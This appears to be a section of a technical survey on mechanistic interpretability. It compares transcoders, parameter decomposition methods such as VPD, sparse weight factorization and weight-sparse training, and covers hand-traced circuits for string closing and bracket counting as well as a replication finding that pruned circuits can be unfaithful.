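Reading the transcoder's virtual weights could avoid the need to build a new graph for every prompt, but interference weights make this difficult. Ameisen and colleagues succeeded for additions such as 36 + 59 by keeping only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 fed features for a sum ending in 5. The restriction removed connections to features unrelated to addition, but few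 other behaviours have a complete list of inputs that could be used to select features this way. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) takes the same approach to vision transformers, arguing that one can read general circuits directly from a cross-layer transcoder's weights because they are the same for every image.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders imitate a layer with a function of a different form, so their features are hard to relate to the layer's original weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for components that add up to the network's weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*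 (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called APD impractical because of the compute it requires and its sensitivity to settings, and introduced a successor, SPD, that needs less compute.

The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first that its developers applied to a full language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent that reads the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't cover, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition.

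A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. To test these estimates, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 may be fully present, absent or anything in between. The model's output should hardly change, whichever multipliers we choose within these ranges.

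This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant if they were only tested together. But removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD must treat both as important. SPD tries random combinations, while VPD also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

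Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 of them were important at a given token. Random ablations of the rest raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats, a level the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training compute. Keeping only the subcomponents with g above one half raised the loss to 3.02 nats, a level the original model had reached after 8 percent of its compute.

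They then looked for the subcomponents behind one prediction. After `The princess lost`, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, once with the adversarial test and once without it:

| | With the adversarial test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with the others suppressed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
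| With the others suppressed at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| With the others suppressed adversarially | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other responds to "lost" by promoting pronouns. Together they are sufficient for the answer and give it a higher probability than the full model does. But they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions, so for some choices of which other parts to remove, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero. Many published circuits passed only tests like the one used for the small graph, so they may also be far from complete.

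It is debatable how demanding such a test should be. The VPD decomposition fails if the search for damaging combinations runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 25 nats after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that full robustness wouldn't be desirable, because the search can eventually find combinations that have little to do with how the model normally works.

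VPD has two advantages over transcoders. First, it applies to attention layers in the same way as to MLP layers, and it can find computations that several heads share. For example, a query subcomponent for "is" and similar verbs matched a key subcomponent for "it", mostly in one head and partly in another. Second, allowing up to four times as many subcomponents didn't increase the number in use, whereas transcoders split their features further as they grew. The researchers also edited the model by changing a single subcomponent, which made it predict surprised faces in place of other emoticons.

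VPD also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same loss in accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives. A commenter on Braun and colleagues' announcement of the method pointed out that it would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every token, because nothing in the data would show that they were separate.

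### Sparse factors

VPD's subcomponents are few per input, but each still reads from and writes to every dimension. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make these connections sparse as well. They approximate each weight matrix as a product

W ≈ AB

in which most entries of A and B are exactly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A product of sparse matrices can be much denser than its factors. If 1,000 units each have 10 inputs and 10 outputs, A and B have 20,000 nonzero entries between them, but their product can have up to 100,000.

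The method assumes that such factors exist, at least approximately, and doesn't require training a replacement network. It chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of the model's activations. For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough, compared with about a million for the trained alternatives. The resulting circuits also had far fewer connections than circuits from transcoders or a modified form of VPD. (The original form of VPD never reached the accuracy needed for a fair comparison.)

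Yan and colleagues tested whether factoring alone explained the smaller number of connections. They split the same matrix exactly into two dense factors in two other ways, and both needed more connections than the sparse factors to preserve or disrupt the model's behaviour. Sparsity therefore accounted for at least part of the reduction.

Their most ambitious test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number. The small errors added up to a loss of 3.90 nats. Further training of the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained from the start with equally few nonzero weights. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the model trained from the start used 2.9 billion. Because the further training changed the values,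 the resulting circuits describe a model derived from GPT-2 rather than GPT-2 itself.

There is little evidence at larger scale, since the study replaced only one matrix in its largest model, Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues warn that the units can vary with the objective, the sample of activations, the starting point and the number of nonzero weights allowed. They also found interactions between units, which are evidence against treating each unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

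### Transcoders with few connections

A transcoder's features are sparse in activation, but each can still receive input from nearly every earlier feature. Many weak inputs can add up to a large effect, just as they can between neurons. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, an early-stage project posted online, tries to remove most of these connections during training. Each connection, or virtual weight, gets a learned on/off switch, and training penalizes every switch that is on. The switches are the same for all inputs, because the goal is a general circuit instead of one for each prompt.

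In a test on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, the reconstructions improved as expected when features had more connections. Many of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies took input from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". But one feature for capitalized words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features that responded to "of" in different contexts. Without feature splitting, one connection from a single "of" feature would have replaced most of these.

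Most of the transcoder's features never activated, which probably made its reconstructions worse, and attention patterns still came from the original model. The author calls the results ambiguous and expects interpretability to improve clearly only below about 20 connections per feature. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a sparse set of connections exists.

### Does the description reflect the model?

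All these methods search for a sparse description, so finding one is weak evidence that the model works that way. The main objection is that the result may reflect the fitting procedure more than the model. Barez and colleagues report that training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random seeds, often reproduces fewer than half of the features. The model is the same both times, so the differences must come from the fitting. Common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary.

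The number of features also affects what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The model may still have a general mechanism for saying "during".

The sparsity penalty also biases cross-layer transcoders toward using one feature that writes to several layers instead of a separate feature for each. Each feature's penalty depends on the combined length of all its output directions. If a feature writes to four layers with a direction of length 1 in each, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate features would have a total length of 4, so the single feature's penalty is at most half of theirs. This bias is useful when four layers repeat the same step, but it can also hide real steps.

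Suppose one layer computes "Texas" from "Dallas", and a later layer computes "Austin" from "Texas". A transcoder could learn one early feature for questions about Dallas's state capital that writes both results directly. Its reconstructions would be accurate, but the graph would wrongly show that "Texas" played no part in producing "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar risk in the Copenhagen example. In the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this.

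They reply that a graph only gives hypotheses, which still have to be tested in the original model. If the graph shows "Texas" activating "Austin", suppressing the Texas direction in the original model should weaken "Austin". Across many pairs of features, the rank correlation between the earlier feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72. That would be unlikely if the graphs were mostly products of the fitting.

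The agreement is better for nearby effects than for distant ones. One layer after a change, the original model and the corrected replacement had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction). The differences then grew with every layer. Most case studies changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Such tests can confirm that a group of features has roughly the effect the graph predicts, but they support individual connections much less. They also might not reveal a step that the graph leaves out, because the researcher would have to know what to look for.

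VPD addresses the objection differently. Its pieces must add up to the model's own weights and hold up under a search for damaging ablations. These conditions rule out many arbitrary descriptions but don't prove that only one remains. The developers also say they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one.

Another response is to change the model so that its description is less ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that fine-tunes a language model together with its sparse autoencoder while keeping the feature directions nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has only one sparse description, and training can recover it reliably.

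## Training networks with few connections

Most methods in the previous section fit a sparse description to a trained dense model. Gao and colleagues make the model itself sparse, so a researcher can trace the connections it uses rather than those in a fitted description.

### The argument for few connections

OpenAI describes the work as a bet that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, will be easier to understand. The argument behind the bet has four premises:

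1. When connections are scarce, it is costly to spread a concept over many units.
2. Concepts therefore settle in few units during training.
3. Each behaviour then has a small circuit.
4. People can understand and check a small circuit.

Spreading information across more dimensions of the residual stream takes more weights. Suppose one neuron detects an opening double quotation mark and ten later neurons use this information. If it travels along one dimension, it takes one outgoing weight and ten incoming ones, 11 in total. If it travels along five dimensions and every later neuron connects to all five, it takes five outgoing weights and 50 incoming ones, 55 in total. A dense network has all these weights anyway, but a network with a fixed number of nonzero weights would have 44 fewer for other connections.

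Limiting the number of connections won't by itself prevent polysemantic units, because two concepts can share a dimension without using any extra weights. Making the network wider should help. The limit applies only to nonzero weights, so researchers can add neurons and dimensions while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which reduces the need for concepts to share them.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested how width affects small networks. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons to classify a formula as true or false. The formula had eight clauses of four variables each, and was true if all four variables in at least one clause were true. After some training, they split each neuron in two, divided its input weights between the halves, and trained further with the same total number of nonzero weights. Accuracy was 78.7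 percent for the original network, 88.7 percent when they split the inputs at random, and 99.4 percent when they kept each clause's variables together.

Random splits help because they separate clauses that used to share a neuron. Two clauses can still collide in a half-neuron only if it receives all eight of their variables, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 256. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. But a half-neuron has to receive all four variables of a clause to detect it, and only about one of the 16 half-neurons will do so for any given clause. Some clauses probably have no such half-neuron, which would help explain why random splits did worse than splits by clause. Kong and colleagues found similar gains in image classifiers, but didn't test transformers.

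Having few connections also removes most virtual weights. If each neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 dimensions at random and reads from 4, fewer than 1 percent of neuron pairs share a dimension, and all other pairs have a virtual weight of exactly zero. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao considers this the main advantage of the approach. Weight sparsity guarantees that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights, provided we treat the neurons and dimensions as the features. The guarantee doesn't cover a concept that still occupies several neurons or dimensions.

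Gao and colleagues test the third premise most directly, by measuring circuits, and the fourth by trying to explain three circuits by hand. Their evidence for the second is less systematic, and they don't test the first separately. The second premise isn't enough to establish the third, because a behaviour can depend on many concepts even if each concept has its own unit.

### Keeping only the largest weights

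Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions (which the researchers call channels) and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Two OpenAI models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple Python code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to ordinary Python. Some smaller experiments used only the simple code.

Training starts with a dense network and repeats three operations:

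1. Calculate the gradient for every weight, including those currently at zero, and update them all with AdamW, a standard optimizer.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the k entries furthest from zero and set the rest to exactly zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.
3. Lower k slightly, until it reaches its target.

If a matrix has N entries, training lasts T steps and the target is k_final, the number of entries left after step t is

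k_t = N − (N − k_final) · min(1, 2t/T)

If the target is to keep 1 in 1,000 weights, about half of the weights are left after a quarter of the training. The network reaches the target halfway through and trains at that sparsity for the rest. For their largest and sparsest models, the researchers found it better to spread the reduction over the first 80 percent of training.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimizer keeps updating it. But it has to grow enough in a single step to displace one of the surviving weights, or operation 2 sets it back to zero. Each neuron and attention channel also keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons and channels stop working altogether.

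The limit covers embeddings and biases as well as the matrices inside the layers. One part of the model, a table of 4.2 million numbers, stays dense. It scores each possible next token based only on the current token, and the model adds these scores to the logits. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the network doesn't need to use its few connections to memorize which tokens usually follow each other.

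The models also have mild activation sparsity. They keep only the quarter of activations furthest from zero at each neuron layer, at the queries, keys and values, and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The stream itself can still have many nonzero entries. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between prediction quality and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

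### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One is the quotation-mark task, and another is deciding from a file's name whether a program opens the file for reading or writing.

They then search for the smallest circuit that can do each task. A node in such a circuit is one neuron, one query, key or value channel, or one residual channel at the point where a particular layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

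The search learns an on-off switch m_i for each node i. The node's activation x_i becomes

m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̄_i

where m_i is 1 or 0 and x̄_i is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. Each switch depends on an adjustable number, and is on when that number is positive. The switch jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives no useful gradient. For the backward pass, the researchers pretend that it follows a smooth S-shaped curve. They then adjust the numbers to minimize

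task loss + c · (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. Finally, they choose the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15 nats.

This procedure found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution, but tuning it takes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. After pruning, the researchers rescale and shift the circuit's logits because its probabilities are often badly calibrated. They say it's unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

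A switch has the same setting at every token and on every prompt, so Gao and colleagues call their circuits global, whereas an attribution graph explains one prompt at a time. Mean ablation, with the average taken over all pretraining data, also catches components that patching between two similar prompts would miss. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable contains a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but mean ablation erases it, so the circuit has to include the components that track the name.

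### Sixteen times smaller

For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and pruned both at a range of target losses. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

Some of this difference may come from the method removing nodes but not individual edges. In a dense model, every neuron it keeps has an edge to every channel it keeps, so 30 neurons reading from 20 channels count as 600 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those 600 weights would already be zero. Pruning edges as well might shrink the dense circuits considerably, and the researchers would prefer to do so.

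Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in simple English, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The advantage is therefore not just a result of counting edges. However, Drori also found that pruned circuits can misrepresent what the full model does.

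Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. At a constant total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions on ordinary code.

Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron but more possible positions for them, so the positions can carry more information. Recording the positions of one million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits in a network of 10 million weights, and about 11.4 million bits in a network of a billion.

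This fits the argument that width reduces sharing, but the researchers couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in November 2026. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, possibly because a better-trained model uses more regularities for each prediction. If so, that would be a problem for the third premise in more capable models.

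To test whether the circuits are necessary, the researchers reversed the ablation, setting the nodes in a circuit to their averages and leaving the rest of the network intact. The task loss rose sharply, although the circuit was a tiny fraction of the network. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing all three name movers did little damage because other heads compensated. The sparse models should also have kept working if they had strong backups outside their circuits. Because the test removes the whole circuit at once, it doesn't establish that every node in it is necessary.

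### Closing a string

Circuit size is only an indirect measure of how easy a circuit is to understand, so the researchers also explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple. These three are not typical, since average circuit sizes in their scaling experiments range from hundreds to thousands of edges.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

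| Place in the model | Nodes | What they carry |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer, input | channels 205 and 207 | single mark, double mark |
| First MLP layer, neurons | 2790 and 863 | single mark, double mark |
| First MLP layer, output | channels 985 and 460 | any mark, type of mark |
| Attention layer 10, input | channels 985 and 460 | the same |
| Attention layer 10, head 82 | one query, one key, one value | where to look, what to copy |
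| Attention layer 10, output | channel 83 | type of the open string |

In the earlier example, `print("hello`, the embedding of `("` writes to channel 207, which activates neuron 863. The embedding of `('` would write to channel 205 and activate neuron 2790 instead. These two connections are the first two edges.

Both neurons write to both output channels, adding four edges. Channel 985 is positive for either mark, while channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. If each write has a size of 1, the values of channels 985 and 460 are (1, 1) at `("`, (1, −1) at `('` and (0, 0) at all other tokens. The layer has turned the neurons' separate signals for each mark into one signal for whether there is a mark and another for which kind it is.

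Head 82 gets its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460, through one edge each. The key has to be the same for both kinds of quotation mark, so that the head attends to the opening mark in either case, but the value has to differ. The query is a positive constant and needs no edge. If the attention score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, the mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or 98 percent, of the attention. The head's output is then about +0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single one.

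The last edge takes this output to channel 83 at the final token, where a positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`. This completes the answer to the question about the quotation mark, at least for this small model and the prompts in this task.

The researchers checked parts of the explanation on all kinds of code. In one example they selected, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. Some nodes are less consistent. Fixing the query at a constant raised the pretraining loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147, so the constant accounts for most but not all of what the query does.

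The query-key channel, the value channel and the two neurons have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the edges, without any prompts from the task.

### Counting brackets

The second task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. After `values = [[5, 3`, the right token is `]]`. The model has to know how many brackets are open, and its circuit estimates this in three steps:

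1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711).
2. A value channel of head 125 in layer 2 adds these up, so it is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and its output is the average of this value over the context. It writes the average to channel 1249, which represents the depth of nesting.
3. Head 80 in layer 4 uses channel 1249 as its query. If the signal is strong enough, the head writes to channel 1079, which favours `]]`.

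Attention fractions normally add up to one, so a head has to attend to something. Head 80 can avoid this because it has an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention and contributes nothing to the output. Suppose there is one token to attend to, its score is 60 times the depth signal, and the sink has a score of 9. A signal of 0.10 gives the token 5 percent of the attention, and a signal of 0.20 gives it 95 percent. The head therefore works like a switch that flips at 0.15.

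The weak point of this method is the average in step 2. If the value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the model would behave as follows:

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

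These numbers are invented, but both errors occur in the real model. When the researchers put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` on the line before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`. When they made nested lists longer, the signal in channel 1249 shrank, and both the pruned circuit and the complete model began to choose `]`.

According to notes from a talk on the work of Gao and colleagues, the model copes with lists of moderate length because a sink can act like about 100 extra tokens that are always in the average. With two opening brackets, the signal is then 2/110 for a context of 10 tokens and 2/120 for one of 20, a drop of 8 percent instead of the 50 percent without a sink. The signal still falls with length, and a nested list of 120 tokens gives the same signal as a flat list of 10.

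These errors are better evidence for the explanation than the pruned circuit's low task loss. The pruning algorithm optimized that loss directly, whereas the researchers predicted the errors from the mechanism and then found them on inputs unlike those used for pruning. Anyone can repeat the test because OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* contains the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists, a weakness that studying a sparse model helped to find. The dense models may count brackets in the same way as the sparse one, but the shared error doesn't prove this, because other methods could also fail on long lists.

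The simplified diagram, which has seven nodes and four edges, makes the explanation look more complete than it is. The six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. They considered these parts redundant and compensated for removing them by rescaling two of the remaining signals.

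They tested this for layer 3, which seems to amplify the depth signal. Replacing its contribution to channel 1249 with a multiple of layer 2's output raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats, while removing that contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats. So the layer is mostly an amplifier, but that description misses more than a sixth of its effect. The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely, and they think this circuit would be hard to trace without prompts from the task.

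### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit is for the task with sets and strings. A later line should continue `current` with `.add` if the program begins with `current = set()`, and with `+=` if it begins with `current = ""`.

The model appears to use two attention heads. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`. When `current` occurs again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key, finds that position and copies the type from it. An induction circuit has the same two-step structure.

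This partial explanation covers seven channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the route the information takes, but not what every unit on the route does. Gao and colleagues say they "believe" the model uses this algorithm, while they are "confident" about the algorithm for closing strings.

### How readable the rest of the network is

Three circuits cover a tiny part of a model, so they aren't enough to show whether concepts generally end up in few units. The researchers also found that randomly chosen nodes were somewhat interpretable, and that residual stream activations became more concentrated as the weights became sparser, with more values near zero and a few large ones. Both results support the second premise. However, in many circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in more complex tasks.

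Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. A small amount of superposition within groups of a few nodes may be useful to any network, in which case more sparsity wouldn't remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

Another limit is that some units carry information in how active they are. For example, the depth signal in channel 1249 takes different values outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. To explain such a unit, we have to say what each level of activity means as well as when the unit is active.

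The researchers tested how common this is by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. A node took the lower value if its activation was below the midpoint and the higher value otherwise. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. Wider models did better on this test and also had smaller circuits. Models with more nonzero weights did better too, although their circuits were larger. The level of sparsity that gives the smallest circuits may therefore not give the simplest nodes.

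In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing a task first. For each sampled weight, they recorded where in a large amount of text removing it changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

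To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. The share of the damage this repaired is the rule's recovery. They also put the weight back only where the rule did not apply, and called the share repaired the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so its score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule applied to at most half of the tokens and reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text. A rule that applies at random to half of all tokens would score about 0.5.

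| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (by Gao's team) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (by Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (by Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because the two models have the same architecture and training data. Sparse models also have more weights with a large individual effect, which are easier to test. This can't fully explain the difference, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same order among weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

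Single weights can also be more informative than the neuron they belong to. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neurons for quotation marks also have few such weights. Neuron 863 has four, and the weight from channel 207, which the string circuit uses, scored 0.99.

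Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the test. These weights may still have simple roles, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning or grammar. For one weight that helps stop the model from closing a string too early, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

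## Whether a small circuit shows what the network really does

A circuit can be small and readable without being faithful. It is small if it has few nodes and edges, and readable if a person can say what each node responds to and why the connections make sense. We can judge size and readability by looking at the circuit alone. A circuit is faithful if the unmodified network gets its answer in the same way, which we can check only by comparing the circuit with the network.

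*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, describes a case where a reduced model and the full model respond differently to the same change. The researchers had split the weights of a four-layer model into small pieces. After `< u , v`, the full model predicts the closing bracket `>` with a probability of 0.547. When they removed the output of the second attention layer at `v`, the probability fell to 0.015, so the full model clearly needs that output. When they kept only the pieces they had selected for this prediction and removed the same output, the probability stayed at about 1. Someone who studied only this reduced model would conclude that the layer's attention was irrelevant.

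### A replication that finds unfaithful circuits

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained one dense and three sparse transformers, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights are nonzero. The pruning method was close to that of Gao and colleagues, except that Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. There were three tasks:

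- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he".
- Indirect objects: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him".
- Punctuation: decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked readable. In the punctuation circuit, for example, one attention head receives a positive signal from question words such as "do" and a negative one from pronouns such as "you". It attends more to earlier tokens, so its output is positive for "do you" and negative for "you do", which is a sensible way to detect a question. Drori then ran four checks on whether such circuits reflect the full model.

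The first was a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which Drori made "is" the correct next word after a male name and "when" the correct next word after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for the correct word. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

The search could succeed because the model already distinguishes male from female names, so it only had to find some route from that signal to the two words. It had many possible circuits to choose from, since even 10,000 nodes have more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30. Earlier work that Drori cites found that similar methods could get good results on vision tasks from a model with random weights. The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring. It also suggests that other studies could, as a control, compare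 each circuit's size with the size the same search needs for a nonsense version of the task.

The second check compared attention in the full model and the pruned pronoun circuit. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit uses the same head but has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over all tokens contains little except the name. The circuit therefore shows which information the head moves, but not that the full model picks out the name by attending to it.

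A node can also play a different role in a pruned circuit than in the full model. In one indirect-object circuit, a first-layer node has negative activations on female names, while in the full model it has positive activations on male names. Its weights are the same in both, but pruning has removed some of its inputs. Suppose one input adds 1 for any name and another subtracts 1 for a female name. Together they give 1 for male names and 0 for female names. Without the input that adds 1, the node gives 0 for male names and −1 for female names.

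Other nodes changed more drastically. In the pruned model, one node's activation at the final token indicates the gender of the first name and lowers the logit of "him". In the full model, its activation there doesn't depend on the first name. Another node detects questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. Labels based on what these nodes do in the pruned model would therefore be wrong for the full model.

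### Seventy-seven circuits and two rules

The last check was whether circuits behave like the full model on new prompts. For the indirect-object task, Drori pruned only on prompts that contained one male and one female name. Two rules give the right answer on all of them, but only one still works when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
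|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | him | her |

The full model, a sparse one with 3,072 dimensions, is right on 89 percent of the mixed prompts and 81 percent of the same-gender ones. It could not do so well on the same-gender prompts if it mainly chose the opposite of the second name's gender. That rule may still play a minor part, because accuracy is slightly lower on those prompts.

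Drori pruned this model 100 times, varying the random starting point and data order, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15 nats. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they contained only the wrong rule. Runs with otherwise identical settings thus produced circuits that behave in opposite ways on prompts only slightly different from those used for pruning.

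The mistake came partly from the choice of prompts, since including same-gender prompts would have ruled out the wrong rule. But researchers would have to know in advance which rules to distinguish. With a less familiar task, they might not think of the prompts that would expose the mistake.

### The normalization loophole

Small circuits can score so well partly because of the final layer normalization. Pruning removes most of what the network adds to the residual stream, so the residual vector gets shorter. The normalization then scales up whatever is left, as it does when a single head is removed.

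Suppose that in the full model, 40 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that raises the right token's logit, and the whole stream has a length of 20. After division by the length, the part in this direction is 40 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.2. Now suppose pruning keeps five of these nodes and little else, so the length drops to 1. The part in this direction is then 5 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.5, so one eighth of the nodes produce 2.5 times the effect.

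Drori closed this loophole by saving the divisors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. In the example, the five nodes would then give only 0.5/20 = 0.025. As expected, the circuits became much larger at any given loss, but it is less clear whether they became more faithful. In the model with 3,072 dimensions, they did better on same-gender prompts than before, but in one with 1,024 dimensions they did worse. Drori found this surprising and suggests that the pruning settings, which were tuned once for each model and task, may by chance have worked well in one case and badly in the other.

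Gao and colleagues correct the logits after pruning. This gives a similar freedom, even with the divisors frozen, because multiplying all logits by the same number can turn a slight preference for the right token into a strong one.

### What the replication refutes

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results reveal little about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model still has few connections, whichever method we use to find its circuits. But the finding that its circuits are about 16 times smaller than a dense model's relies on pruning. If pruning finds unfaithful circuits in both kinds of model, the ratio for faithful ones could differ. Drori proposes repeating the comparison once there is a better method.

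It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to the original circuits, which came from deeper models and were found with a different ablation. When Drori set removed nodes to their average values (mean ablation), the circuits for pronouns had about 100 nodes, and Drori now thinks these may have been more faithful. A commenter on the post had generally found smaller circuits under mean ablation, the opposite of Drori's result.

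The bracket-counting circuit has the strongest evidence behind it, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors on unusual lists and then found those errors in the full model. A circuit based on the wrong pronoun rule would fail such a test. But they explained only three circuits by hand, while the average sizes they report cover 20 tasks.

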